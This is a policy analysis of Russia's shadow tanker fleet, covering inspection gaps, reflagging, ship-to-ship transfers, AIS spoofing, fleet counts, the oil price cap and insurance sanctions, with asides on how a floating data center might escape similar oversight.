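A tanker can load in a Russian port on the Baltic, sail past several European countries, and unload in India without calling at a port in a Paris MoU member country. Members must inspect the ship only if it calls at one of their ports, even if its European inspection is years overdue. The Paris MoU has acknowledged that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without making port calls and so "fall outside" its regular system.

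Until 2022 the tanker's loading port would have been part of that system. The Paris MoU, the European agreement, suspended Russia from May 20, 2022, so Russian inspectors no longer take part in it. Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo MOU, whose central database is in Moscow under the Russian transport ministry. The link between that database and THETIS is also suspended, which makes it harder for European inspectors to follow a ship's record across the two regions.

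Russian ports do inspect ships for safety. In its Pacific ports, Russia reported inspecting half of the ships that called in 2025, and it detained ships in 5.6 percent of its initial inspections, a higher rate than Europe's. The detention rate under the Black Sea agreement, to which Russia also belongs, was 9.07 percent, the highest under the agreement's present regime, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, a notice from a marine surveyors' institute. But Russia depends on oil revenue, so it has a reason not to delay tankers that carry its exports. The Tokyo MOU's report breaks down inspections by country and by ship type separately, so it doesn't show whether Russian inspectors treat those tankers more leniently.

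China is a major buyer of Russian oil, but its port inspectors are also fairly strict about safety. They made 689 detentions in 2025, more than half the Asia-Pacific total, and detained ships in almost 7 percent of inspections. Malaysia made 3 detentions in 1,184 inspections and Vietnam made 3 in 3,076. Differences in the ships inspected can't explain much of this gap, because high-risk ships accounted for 38 percent of Malaysia's inspections and 49 percent of China's. Singapore concentrates on the worst ships. It inspected only 3 percent of the vessels that called there, but made detentions in 8.5 percent of its inspections.

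India belongs to the Indian Ocean agreement, the IOMOU, which also assigns each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag and inspection history. So a shadow tanker may well face a competent safety inspection where it unloads. But by the time China or India detains a ship, it has already carried its cargo past European coasts, so the detention protects them only from later voyages.

Transfers at sea also let some tankers avoid inspection. If one tanker pumps its oil into another in open water, only the second has to enter the port where the oil comes ashore, so the first can return for another load without being inspected there. European rules cover some anchorages as well as docks, but under the British notice a ship must be there to do business with the port. Two ships transferring oil far from any harbor don't meet that condition.

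### What a safety inspection leaves out

Inspectors who do board a shadow tanker check whether it meets international shipping rules, not whether it complies with sanctions. The Tokyo MOU bases its inspections on fifteen international instruments, which cover safety equipment, pollution, crew training, working conditions, collisions, tonnage, and insurance for oil spills. None concerns where the cargo came from or what the buyer paid. A well-maintained tanker with valid papers can therefore pass with no deficiencies while carrying Russian crude sold far above the price cap.

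A port state may enforce sanctions under its own law, but China and India have not joined the Western measures against Russian oil. The EU bans tankers on its sanctions list from its ports, which also prevents European safety inspectors from examining them.

Safety inspections bear most directly on sanctions evasion when they check for false papers. Under the oil-spill convention, a tanker must carry proof of insurance. The Tokyo MOU has agreed to run an inspection campaign on these certificates, as the Paris MoU did earlier. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee also prompted work on practical guidance for handling ships suspected of fraudulent registration, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

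Inspectors don't seem to detain ships consistently for false papers alone. The IMO announced in May 2025 that Sint Maarten, a Caribbean territory, has no international ship registry. Asia-Pacific inspectors examined ships claiming its flag 32 times that year and detained them only 4 times, though some of those inspections may have taken place before the announcement.

### Ships that seldom enter port

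A vessel that rarely enters port can legally avoid most of this system. Offshore oil units are a useful comparison because they may work in one place for years. In 2025, European inspectors carried out 23 inspections of mobile drilling units and floating production vessels, and Asia-Pacific inspectors carried out 5. None led to a detention. Low numbers are expected because there are far fewer of these units than cargo ships, but port-state control clearly has little to do with their daily operation.

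A data center at sea might have even less reason than a tanker to call at a port. It has no cargo to unload, its results can travel by cable or satellite, and supply boats can bring out crew and spare parts. Unless it operated where a coastal state had authority over it, its condition would depend mainly on its flag state and the classification society its owner had chosen. If it entered port for repairs, inspectors would check its fire protection and its crew's contracts, but they would have no reason under the conventions they enforce to ask how its owner obtained the chips or who was using them.

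## How the shadow tanker fleet was assembled and how it operates

Before 2022, Russian exporters mostly hired tankers one voyage at a time. The price cap threatened this arrangement because many of the available ships had owners or insurers in the countries that imposed it. To keep selling oil above the cap, Russia needed several hundred tankers without such ties. New tankers take years to build, so Russian-linked buyers assembled the fleet mainly from old tankers already in service.

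In April 2025, Estonia detained a ship in the fleet that was then called the *Kiwala*. France boarded it five months later, when it was called the *Boracay*. It is now called the *Phoenix* and is still carrying Russian oil.

### Where the ships came from

*Assessing Russia's Shadow Fleet* (Hilgenstock, Hrybanovskii and Kravtsev, 2024), a Kyiv School of Economics study, traced the origins of 435 tankers that made up the fleet in early 2024. It examined nearly 7,000 tankers that had been carrying oil before the cap began in December 2022 and looked for the characteristics that best distinguished the ships that joined the fleet in 2023 from those that didn't.

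About 90 of the 435 ships had belonged to Sovcomflot and had moved to management companies in Dubai and elsewhere. More than 200 were over 20 years old, had already carried Russian oil, and mostly came from companies outside the G7 and the EU. Their owners would probably have scrapped them without the new trade. Another 100 or so were European-owned ships over 15 years old that had never carried Russian oil before. The study also puts three-quarters of the fleet between 15 and 20 years old, which doesn't quite fit with the count of more than 200 ships over 20, because it leaves only about 110 ships of any other age. By either figure, the fleet was near the end of its normal working life.

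Age matters because of how owners pay for tankers. A bank may lend for as long as 15 years, and it expects the owner to keep the ship properly insured and within the rules until the loan ends. After that, the bank's conditions no longer apply, but repair costs rise, and many owners choose to sell or scrap the ship. Russian-linked buyers offered much more than scrapyards did. They bought more than 600 ageing tankers, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026), a report from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

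By mid-2024, Russia had spent an estimated $8.5 billion on the fleet, according to the researcher Craig Kennedy, whom Hilgenstock and colleagues cite. If all of that went on the 345 or so ships that had not come from Sovcomflot, they cost about $25 million each on average.

The fleet probably earned this back fairly quickly. Hilgenstock and colleagues compared its share of crude shipments from Russia's Baltic ports with the discount on Urals, Russia's main export grade, against Brent, the international benchmark. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, the discount was about $4.40 a barrel smaller, with a margin of error from $2.60 to $6.30. If the fleet caused the whole difference, each 10-point increase would be worth about $1.6 billion a year for every million barrels of Urals exported per day. This is likely an overestimate, because buyers also grew less wary of Russian oil over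 time, which would have narrowed the discount anyway.

Shipowners profit as well. Lin (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, reports that in August 2026 an Aframax, a mid-sized tanker that holds around 700,000 barrels, could earn about $88,000 a day carrying oil from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to India. The worldwide average for such ships was about $74,000 a day.

The EU now requires its shipowners to get authorization before selling a tanker that might end up in this trade. Owners elsewhere face no such rule, and Hilgenstock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the world's ordinary fleet still contained 3.6 times as many suitable crude tankers as Russia would need to stop using Western shipping entirely. Kravtsev and Pavytska (2025) found in *Emerging and Unsanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers* that 60 more shadow tankers began carrying Russian crude in the first seven months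 of 2025, and 55 began carrying refined products. Recruitment has since slowed. Wickenden and Levi (2026) found in *Ukrainian refinery strikes see Russia's oil product exports hit record lows* that only five shadow tankers carried Russian oil for the first time in August 2026.

Assembling the shadow fleet relied on a large second-hand tanker market. A buyer could use a 16-year-old tanker to carry Russian oil without changing anything on board. Someone building a fleet of floating data centers might find old hulls just as easily, but would still have to obtain and install the computers.

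### What Russia took from Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea had shadow fleets before Russia did. Until 2022, people in the industry mainly used the term "shadow fleet" for tankers that switched off their transponders while carrying Iranian or Venezuelan oil. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, it chartered some of those ships.

Few tankers from other countries' shadow trades joined Russia's fleet for good. Hilgenstock and colleagues counted 575 such tankers and judged most of them unsuitable for Russia. Many were supertankers, which were too large, and others had owners who would not have given Russia enough control. So Russia seems to have adopted the methods of these trades more than it took over their ships.

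The fleets still overlap. At the end of August 2026, 45 shadow tankers that had carried Russian oil were sailing under false flags, and 14 of them had also carried Iranian oil. Wickenden and Levi also looked at 30 falsely flagged tankers that had gone idle for more than a year and then started work again. Eighteen came back under a false flag, mostly to carry oil from Iran, Venezuela or Oman. The other 12 returned under genuine flags, and all went back to carrying Russian oil. A tanker that stops carrying Russian oil may therefore just have switched to another sanctioned customer.

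### Who owns and runs the ships

Three companies usually share responsibility for a tanker. The registered owner holds title, a ship manager finds cargoes and runs the business, and a safety manager is responsible for maintenance and crew. In the shadow fleet, these companies are often in different countries, and outsiders can't tell who controls them.

Kravtsev and Pavytska examined 26 crude tankers that had joined the fleet in early 2025 and were not yet on any Western sanctions list. Nine of them belonged to companies in Seychelles, Mauritius and the Marshall Islands that each operated a single tanker. Most of the companies in each country shared an address, and none published any information about its business. For example, the *Balu 6*, owned by a company in Mauritius, and the *Aura 1*, owned by a company in Seychelles, both flew Panama's flag. On paper the two owners were unrelated,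 but the same Chinese firm was the safety manager of both ships.

Shipowners normally own each ship through a separate company, so if one tanker causes a spill, the victims can't easily claim against the owner's other ships. In the shadow fleet, this also limits the damage from sanctions, because sanctioning one company affects only one ship. The owner of a floating data center could do the same, since the arrangement doesn't depend on the cargo.

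Kaca and Pastucha argue that Russia's leadership directs the fleet centrally, through state-linked companies such as Sovcomflot and the oil producer Rosneft. They also say that 2Rivers, an oil-trading group in the United Arab Emirates, controls a large share of the ships. Much of the public evidence comes from journalists and from governments' stated reasons for sanctions, so outsiders can't check all of it. The evidence is more convincing for the former Sovcomflot tankers, whose earlier ownership is on record, than for ships that passed through several anonymous companies.

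### From *Kiwala* to *Phoenix*

The *Phoenix* has had at least eight other names, which the maritime lawyer Kravets (2026) lists in *Your Papers, Please*: *Pacific Apollo*, *Virgo Sun*, *P. Fos*, *Odysseus*, *Varuna*, *Kiwala*, *Pushpa* and *Boracay*. Kravets also lists its flags before the Russian one: Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon and Djibouti. At one point it also claimed Benin's flag, though it was never on Benin's register.

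Some of these changes may have been innocent, as a new owner often renames a ship and moves it to another register. But frequent changes make a ship harder to follow. A port agent who searches for "Boracay" will miss what happened to the ship when it was called *Kiwala*, and a registry may need days to answer a question about a ship that claims its flag. Anyone who checks the IMO number can still connect the names. Some crews therefore also broadcast a false IMO number, according to Kaca and Pastucha.

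In April 2025, Estonia detained the tanker, then named the *Kiwala* and flying Djibouti's flag. Officials found that it wasn't on any register, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Капитан танкера Boracay российского «теневого флота» приговорён во Франции к году тюрьмы*. Estonia later released the ship, and it changed its name and flag.

By September 27 the tanker was named the *Boracay* and was carrying oil from Russia to India. The French frigate *Auvergne* approached it in international waters off Ushant, an island near the coast of Brittany. The tanker showed no flag. According to Infostart's *Franciaországban börtönt kapott egy elfogott orosz tankhajó kapitánya* (2026), the crew raised Benin's flag an hour later, but by then Benin had told France that it had no oil tankers on its register. The captain, a Chinese citizen, said that they didn't fly a flag when it rained and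 that he needed the owner's permission to let anyone aboard. After an hour and a half of argument, French sailors took over the ship without resistance.

French authorities diverted the tanker to the port of Saint-Nazaire and searched it for several days. On board they found two Russians who worked for a security company with ties to Russian intelligence, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Court Sentences Shadow Fleet Tanker's Captain to One Year in Prison* (2026). The tanker had passed Denmark at about the time that drones disrupted traffic at Copenhagen's airport, and officials suspected that someone had launched them from its deck. France has published no other evidence of this from the search. After the search, the tanker continued its voyage.

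French prosecutors investigated two possible offenses, failure to prove the ship's nationality and refusal to obey the navy. They charged only the captain, and only with the refusal, according to haqqin.az's *Во Франции вынесли приговор капитану танкера Boracay*. A court in Brest tried him in his absence and on March 30, 2026, sentenced him to a year in prison and a fine of €150,000. It also issued a warrant for his arrest.

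His lawyer announced an appeal. He argued that French law doesn't apply in international waters and that the case belonged in a Chinese court under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 97 of the convention does limit who may prosecute, but only after collisions and other navigational incidents, and disobeying a warship doesn't obviously count as one. The Brest court rejected the lawyer's argument, but a higher court may reconsider it.

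The tanker returned to the trade after both detentions. The French court sentenced the captain while the captain was at sea, and the charge didn't concern the owner, the oil or the false flag. By January 2026 the ship had joined Russia's register, as many other shadow tankers have done, and it has since carried crude oil between Russia and China. The Russian flag makes the ship's business obvious to any bank or port, but it also gives the ship a genuine nationality again, so a foreign navy can no longer board it for being stateless.

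### Transfers at sea

To transfer oil at sea, two tankers pull alongside each other, at anchor or moving slowly. The practice is common and usually legal. It lets smaller tankers that fit into a shallow port fill a supertanker offshore, which saves money on a long voyage. It also moves the oil off the ship that loaded it, so the second tanker's route alone doesn't reveal that the oil came from Russia. Crews may also blend the cargo with other oil, and traders may change its papers.

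Ship-to-ship transfers of oil from Russia's Baltic ports rose sharply when the price cap began, then fell as Russia acquired enough ships of its own. According to Hilgenstock and colleagues, nearly 60 percent of the tankers that unloaded oil in these transfers in the first quarter of 2024 belonged to the shadow fleet, but 84 percent of those that received it did not. Much of the oil was therefore returning to ordinary shipping. Off Malaysia, for example, five tankers with doubtful insurance pumped Russian and possibly Iranian fuel into a storage tanker called the *A Jewel*. Tankers with standard Western insurance then collected the fuel.

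Greater scrutiny has moved ship-to-ship transfers more than it has stopped them. Kaca and Pastucha report that transfers have shifted from old sites such as Greece's Laconian Gulf and the waters around Gibraltar to areas farther from shore and parts of Africa and Asia. Ten transfers of Russian oil products still took place in EU waters in August 2026, but G7+ tankers (those with an owner or insurer in a sanctioning country) carried out all ten. A transfer alone is therefore a poor sign that a tanker belongs to the shadow fleet.

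The fleet can also bring fuel into Russia. After Ukrainian strikes on its refineries caused shortages, Russia bought gasoline in August 2026 from an Indian refinery that runs on Russian crude. Each cargo moved from one tanker to another off Egypt on its way to a Russian Arctic port. Every cargo traveled on a sanctioned ship, and four of the six ships involved had flown a false flag in the previous two years.

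### Silent and false positions

Ships above a certain size must carry AIS, a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed to prevent collisions. The system relies on honest reporting. The position comes from the ship's GPS receiver, but nothing in the message proves that it is true, and the crew types in details such as the destination. In the summer of 2026, the *Phoenix* broadcast its destination as "FOR ORDER," which names no port.

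A tanker's crew can switch the transponder off or make it report a false position. Switching it off is simpler, but insurers and ports treat a long gap in transmissions as a warning sign, so a ship that keeps transmitting attracts less suspicion. The false position is meant to deceive people who track ships remotely, such as sanctions officials and oil analysts.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common false positions are. They examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They counted a position as implausible if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 kilometers from where the ship's earlier movement predicted it would be. If many ships in one area showed the same errors at the same time, an outside transmitter had probably overpowered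 their GPS. An error limited to one ship could be due to a faulty transponder or a crew falsifying the position.

The researchers then compared the ships with American, European and British sanctions lists. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their own position. The lower figure includes only ships for which at least 70 percent of positions over half an hour were implausible, while the higher one includes any ship with at least one implausible position.

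One of the clearest cases was the *Hyperion*, a tanker that several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil. During voyages to China it broadcast positions inland near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route broadcast nothing unusual. Other cases are harder to interpret because some ships broadcast the identity of a sanctioned vessel that may not have been involved. The method also misses false tracks that look physically possible, so it is least likely to detect crews that falsify their routes carefully. The true number could therefore lie outside the range.

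Radar satellites can be used to check port activity through cloud and darkness without relying on ships' crews. Their images of a port change between passes as ships arrive and leave. In *Watching Trade from Space*, Jung (2025) used these changes, along with night-time lights and information about each port, to estimate how much trade a port handles. Jung built the model on American ports and applied it to Russian ones, then compared the results with PortWatch, an International Monetary Fund database that estimates trade from AIS signals.

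For three years before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the difference between port activity recorded by AIS and activity estimated from radar stayed roughly constant. After the invasion, the two measures diverged at Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports. Activity in the AIS record fell by about half (0.66 log points), while the radar-based estimate rose by about 7 percent (0.07 log points). In Russia's Far East, the two measures continued to move together. The gap was widest after the EU's embargo on Russian crude began in December 2022. Among individual ports, it grew most at the Kavkaz oil terminal, an anchorage in the Kerch Strait where tankers transfer cargo.

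Jung reads this as consistent with ships working in port with their transponders off. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because only 23 Russian ports appear in both records and a gap this large could arise by chance about 4 to 6 percent of the time. The radar can detect movement at a berth but can't identify the cargo, so Jung doesn't estimate how much oil the AIS record missed.

False GPS signals from outside the ship may also explain part of the gap. Raymaker and colleagues found that such signals had affected between 902 and 2,297 vessels in the Black Sea, many of them near the Russian oil port of Novorossiysk. If the signals made a ship appear to be away from the port, PortWatch could have missed its visit even though the crew was hiding nothing.

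Both studies suggest that AIS is least reliable where sanctions officials most need it. Satellite images can fill some gaps, but they are expensive and don't cover every place at every hour, and an analyst often has to confirm a match by eye.

### How many ships there are

Published counts of the shadow fleet range from 150 to more than 2,000 ships, mostly because they count different things.

| Ships | Date | What the count includes | Source |
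|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | August 2026 | Shadow tankers that exported Russian oil during the month | Wickenden and Levi |
| 435 | Early 2024 | Tankers in the Russian trade with no Western owner, manager or standard insurance | Hilgenstock and colleagues |
| 673 | July 2026 | Ships on the EU's list | gCaptain |
| At least 700 | April 2026 | Ships dedicated to the Russian shadow trade | Kaca and Pastucha |
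| 1,480 | December 2025 | Active tankers in the shadow trades of all countries | TankerTrackers, cited by Kaca and Pastucha |
| 2,083 | June 2026 | Tankers that have violated sanctions, or may have | S&P Global, cited by Lin |

The lowest figure, 150, counts only tankers that loaded Russian oil in a single month. A voyage from the Baltic to India and back takes many weeks, so a tanker can work steadily in this trade and still not load in a given month. Other tankers are left out because they are idle or carrying another country's oil. The *Phoenix* belongs to the fleet all year but is counted among the 150 only in months when it loads Russian oil.

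The EU's total of 673 and the Polish institute's 700 don't cover exactly the same ships. The EU also lists vessels for carrying military equipment or stolen Ukrainian grain, and some shadow tankers aren't on its list. The United States and the United Kingdom keep their own lists. In December 2025, more than 1,300 different ships appeared on at least one of the three.

Counts also depend on whether researchers include borderline ships. Hilgenstock and colleagues include Sovcomflot's tankers, while Lloyd's List leaves them out. Tankers can change category, too. By September 2025, three of the 60 crude tankers that had joined the fleet that year had obtained standard Western insurance.

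The smaller figures are more useful for understanding the oil trade because they show how many ships Russia uses. The larger ones better indicate how many tankers sanctions officials have to watch. According to TankerTrackers' figures, the shadow trades of all countries used about 600 tankers before 2022 and 1,480 by the end of 2025. The 2025 total is roughly a fifth of the world's oil tankers.

### How much of Russia's oil they carry

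In August 2026, shadow tankers carried a little over half of Russia's seaborne oil, and nearly all of that traveled on ships already under sanctions. Wickenden and Levi give these shares by volume:

| Cargo | Sanctioned shadow tankers | Other shadow tankers | G7+ tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All oil | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Crude oil | 61% | 5% | 34% |
| Refined products | 19% | 9% | 72% |

Refined products rely much more on Western shipping. Hilgenstock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this was probably because the price cap on products such as diesel was higher than the price Russia could get for them. Western companies could therefore carry them legally, and Russia had less need of its own tankers.

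The fleet's share of crude grew from about 20 percent in April 2022 to 83 percent in April 2024, then fell to 66 percent by August 2026. The first two figures come from Hilgenstock and colleagues and the last from Wickenden and Levi, who define the fleet slightly differently, but the decline is too large for the difference in definitions to explain all of it.

Sanctions on individual ships and lower oil prices both pushed some of the oil back to Western-linked tankers. Urals crude fell below $40 a barrel in early July 2026, under the EU's cap of $44.10, so European companies could legally carry it. Greek operators moved 26.4 million barrels of Russian crude that month, their most in nearly three years. The share of crude on tankers with ties to the G7 and its allies rose for the fourth month in a row, to 36.2 percent by Lin's figures.

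Prices then recovered, and in August Urals averaged $69.90 a barrel. If every company had obeyed the cap, most Western-linked tankers should have stopped carrying Russian crude, but they still carried about a third of it. Wickenden and Levi suspect that some traders understate the price in the documents they give shipowners and insurers, who cannot directly check what the buyer paid.

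## Insurance, the price cap and bans on shipping services

Western governments can demand these price documents because much of Russia's oil trade still depends on companies in their countries. A tanker needs insurance, safety certificates, a bank to finance its cargo, and a crew. A foreign warship cannot legally stop a tanker on the high seas over the price of its oil, but a government can forbid its country's insurers to cover the tanker. This makes private companies responsible for much of the enforcement, though they often lack the information to do it well.

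### The services a tanker needs

Protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance pays for the harm a ship does to others, including collision damage and pollution. A large oil spill can cost far more than an old tanker is worth, so reputable ports and cargo owners avoid ships without this cover. According to Brookings' 2025 analysis *Increase pressure or silently acquiesce*, the vast majority of oceangoing ships get it from the International Group of P&I Clubs, an alliance of insurers owned by shipowners. The clubs, none of which is Russian, share their largest claims and buy reinsurance together, which makes it hard for a newcomer to offer the same protection.

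A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil also needs a certificate under the international oil-spill convention. The insurer first confirms in writing that it will pay for pollution damage up to the convention's limit. The flag state normally issues the certificate based on that document, and the ship shows the certificate to inspectors in port. After a spill, victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they don't have to find the owner behind a shell company. But this protects them only if the insurer can pay, and a careless registry may accept an insurer it knows nothing about.

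Most of the leading classification societies are in Europe, the United States and Japan, so sanctions can apply to them too. Brookings notes that the United States can cut a company off from the oil trade because traders usually pay in dollars. Governments have less influence over crews, because many seafarers come from countries that haven't joined the sanctions.

A floating data center would not need the insurance certificate required for an oil cargo, though a large seagoing ship generally needs one for spills of its own fuel. The owner would probably also want to insure the computers. Western governments could forbid their companies to provide any of this insurance, but only if they knew which vessel to exclude.

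### How a price reaches the insurer

The governments behind the price cap wanted Russia to earn less from its oil without exporting less of it. Brookings estimates that world oil prices could rise by around 80 percent if Russia stopped exporting. The governments therefore aimed to set the cap below the market price but above the cost of production, so that Russia would still profit from each barrel. Wickenden and Levi put that cost at about $15 a barrel on average. Refined products have separate caps of $100 a barrel for the more valuable ones and $45 for the less valuable ones.

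Suppose a trading company in Dubai buys crude at a Russian Baltic port and hires a Greek tanker insured in London. The trader knows what it paid, so it signs an attestation, a written statement that the price was no higher than the cap, and gives it to the shipowner. The shipowner relies on that statement to carry the oil and gives the insurer its own assurance, which allows the insurer to keep covering the ship.

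The insurer usually sees neither the sales contract nor the payment, and because P&I policies normally run for a year, it doesn't negotiate a new one for each cargo. If the price attestation turns out to be false, a company that relied on it in good faith is generally safe from punishment. This is reasonable, since the company had no way to know the price, but it leaves the trader as the main party to blame. According to Wickenden and Levi, opaque companies outside the sanctioning countries, such as those in the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, trade most Russian crude. Western prosecutors have little power over these companies.

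Wickenden and Levi propose that insurers obtain a bank statement, verified by the bank, that shows the price of the oil. This would make forgery harder, but it might not reveal a second payment through another company or an inflated shipping fee that hides part of the price.

A similar rule for computing would have the same weakness. A government could require the operator of a data center at sea to attest that no banned customer uses its accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. But an insurer in London would know even less about who was using the chips than it knows about what a trader paid for oil.

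### The cap against the market

The cap on crude was $60 a barrel until September 2025, when the EU cut it to $47.60, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. The present cap of $44.10 took effect on February 1, 2026. The European Commission (2026) averaged the daily prices of Urals crude at Baltic and Black Sea ports over 22 weeks, using data from the price-reporting agencies Platts and Argus, and set the cap 15 percent below the average of $51.90.

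A cap that follows the market rises when oil gets more expensive. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell sharply and oil prices rose. If Urals had averaged $100 over a full reference period, the same 15 percent rule would have put the cap at $85. The Commission proposed pausing the adjustments because the mechanism "was not made for market shocks" of this kind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s 21st sanctions package on Russia clamps down on energy*. It had suggested a pause until January 2027. The final package suspended the adjustments until July 14, 2027, though the EU can still review the cap before then, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*.

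Wickenden and Levi estimate that full enforcement of the price caps on crude and refined products would have cut Russia's oil export revenue in August 2026 by 15 percent, or about €1.7 billion, compared with no compliance. Urals crude averaged $69.90 a barrel that month. If half of the oil on G7+ tankers had been sold at or below the caps, they estimate that the loss would have been about €853 million.

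These losses are modest because the cap covers only part of the trade. Lowering the price of Urals from $69.90 to $44.10 is a 37 percent cut, but only about a third of Russian crude traveled on G7+ tankers, so by this rough calculation crude revenue would have fallen by about 13 percent. The published estimate, which also includes refined products, is based on the share of oil that G7+ tankers actually carried, but strict enforcement would give exporters a reason to move more of it to shadow tankers.

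Urals crude averaged $101.70 a barrel in October, more than twice the cap and the highest monthly figure since the invasion of Ukraine (ABC Color, *Rusia obtuvo en octubre los mayores ingresos por venta de combustibles fósiles*, 2026). Yet *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) found that G7+ tankers still moved 37 percent of Russia's seaborne oil, including refined products. A fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on products, would have cost Russia €3.4 billion in October, or a quarter of its seaborne oil revenue. The estimate for August was €3 billion, or 26 percent. The higher oil price increased the loss on each barrel under the cap, but tankers subject to the cap carried fewer barrels.

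The price cap worked better at first. According to Brookings, Russia kept exporting 4 to 5 million barrels of crude a day, while the discount on Urals against Brent once reached $30 a barrel. By the spring of 2025 the discount had shrunk to around $10, probably because evasion had increased. Wickenden and Levi conclude that the cap worked only briefly, and only for Urals. Russia's Pacific export grade, ESPO, has consistently sold above the cap because of strong demand from China and other Pacific markets.

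The European Commission takes a more favorable view in a report it sent to EU governments in November 2026. According to The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline*, the Commission estimates that without the cap, Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude exports and $10 billion to $15 billion more from refined products since March. The Commission was assessing its own policy, and its figures probably overstate the cap's effect. Urals sold for $22 less than Brent in August, but buyers would demand some discount even without a cap, because of the EU's import ban and the risk of dealing with sanctioned ships. The sanctions may have reduced Russia's gain from the crisis, but it still earned $102 billion from crude in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

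### Replacing Western insurance

A shadow tanker carrying oil above the cap has to find insurance elsewhere. Russian insurers took over much of this business, with reinsurance from a company owned by Russia's central bank. Some of these insurers are large, established companies, so their policies are not necessarily worthless. But it's hard for an outsider to judge whether the insurers could pay for a major spill, and sanctions on an insurer could delay payment to victims in Europe. Wickenden and Levi estimate that a spill from a tanker with doubtful insurance could cost taxpayers in coastal countries more than €1 billion.

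Other tankers use small insurers that port officials have barely heard of, and some of these insurers are shams. Ro Marine, a Norwegian company, issued insurance papers to shadow tankers although it had no license to sell insurance. Norway is home to two of the International Group's clubs, so a Norwegian address would have looked respectable to a busy registry official. Norway's financial regulator ordered Ro Marine to stop, but the tankers could look for another source of worthless papers.

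In 2026, PortNews reported that the EU was moving to ban all tankers insured in Russia. Such a rule would spare officials from assessing each Russian policy, but it could encourage owners to hide a Russian insurer behind a company in another country.

### Asking for proof of insurance

In *The 'shadow fleet'*, a 2024 UK government policy paper, 49 countries and the EU called on port states to make sure that ships carry valid state certificates of insurance. China and India, the main buyers of Russian crude, did not sign, and most shadow tankers stay out of the signatories' ports.

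Since October 2024, Britain has asked suspicious tankers passing through the English Channel for proof of insurance. Several countries around the Baltic later agreed to do the same. By July 2025, Britain had challenged 343 ships, but that figure doesn't show how many were uninsured. Britain can't stop a ship in transit through the Strait of Dover merely because its captain doesn't answer. Officials can still learn from the answers which insurers the fleet uses, and they can use a refusal to help decide which ships to sanction.

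At a meeting in Paris on December 4, 2026, about 40 countries discussed forming a group to monitor ships' insurance status, which could trigger a boarding, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Missing insurance is not one of the Convention on the Law of the Sea's grounds for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas, so officials would probably need another suspicion there, such as a false flag. Insurance records could help them identify a false flag, because a policy may name a different flag from the one a ship claims.

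France and Britain issued a statement with 17 other countries and the EU. The signatories did not include Denmark, whose straits connect the Baltic to the North Sea, or Greece, the leading shipowning country.

Participants in the meeting also backed penalties for companies that provide maritime services to the shadow fleet. The EU planned to include these penalties in its next sanctions package, as Deutschlandfunk's *Europäische Staaten weiten Sanktionen gegen russische Schattenflotte aus* (2026) reported. They might deter a small insurer that also wants European customers, but a Russian insurer that already works entirely outside the Western market has less to lose.

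### The ban on maritime services

The EU could also forbid its companies to help move Russian oil, whatever its price. The Commission proposed this for crude in January 2026, when oil was plentiful and Russian prices were falling. According to Wickenden and Levi, the ban would have been the first of these measures to target the volume of Russia's exports.

The EU's 20th sanctions package, adopted in April, created the legal basis for a ban covering Russian crude and refined products. The ban would apply to their transport and all related services, including insurance, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Before the ban can start, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief must coordinate with the G7 and the other countries in the price cap, then make a joint proposal. The Council, where the member governments vote, would set the start date and give companies time to wind down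 their contracts.

The EU has a practical reason to wait for the G7 before banning these services. If it acted alone, a Turkish shipowner with an EU insurer could switch to one in London. The EU insurer would lose a customer, and the oil would keep moving. Greece and Malta feared that their shipping industries would suffer this way without G7 backing, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

By April, however, the Hormuz crisis had made oil scarce. A ban that reduced Russian exports would have raised prices further, including for the countries that imposed it. The sanctions-data company Kharon noted that the United States had just extended a suspension of its own sanctions on Russian oil. The United States has also not tightened its price cap along with the rest of the coalition, so an agreement to ban services altogether seems unlikely while the shortage lasts.

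The EU has adopted narrower bans on services for Russian gas shipping. Its 20th sanctions package prohibits financing, brokering and technical assistance for Russian-linked liquefied natural gas (LNG) tankers and for icebreakers, according to Steptoe. From January 2027, the ban extends to all other LNG tankers operating in Russia. LNG tankers are scarcer and more specialized than oil tankers, which should make replacements harder to find. But Ukraine's foreign minister warned in Paris that they could become a "new shadow gas fleet."

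Governments at the Paris meeting also agreed to restrict fuel shipments to Russia. The National's *Paris summit puts Russian ships on notice of boardings* (2026) reported that the EU planned to adopt sanctions on Russia's oil imports in mid-December 2026, which the Kremlin's spokesman called "banditry." Wickenden's *September 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reported that Russia imported 234,000 tonnes of refined products by sea in September, 55 percent of it from Turkey and most of the rest from Morocco. Blocking these cargoes would not deprive other countries of oil, so the shortage that stalled the export ban is not a reason to let them through. But neither Turkey nor Morocco is in the EU, and Russia has already used sanctioned tankers to bring in gasoline from India. The restrictions may make the fuel more expensive to deliver without stopping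 the shipments.

### What a ban would give up

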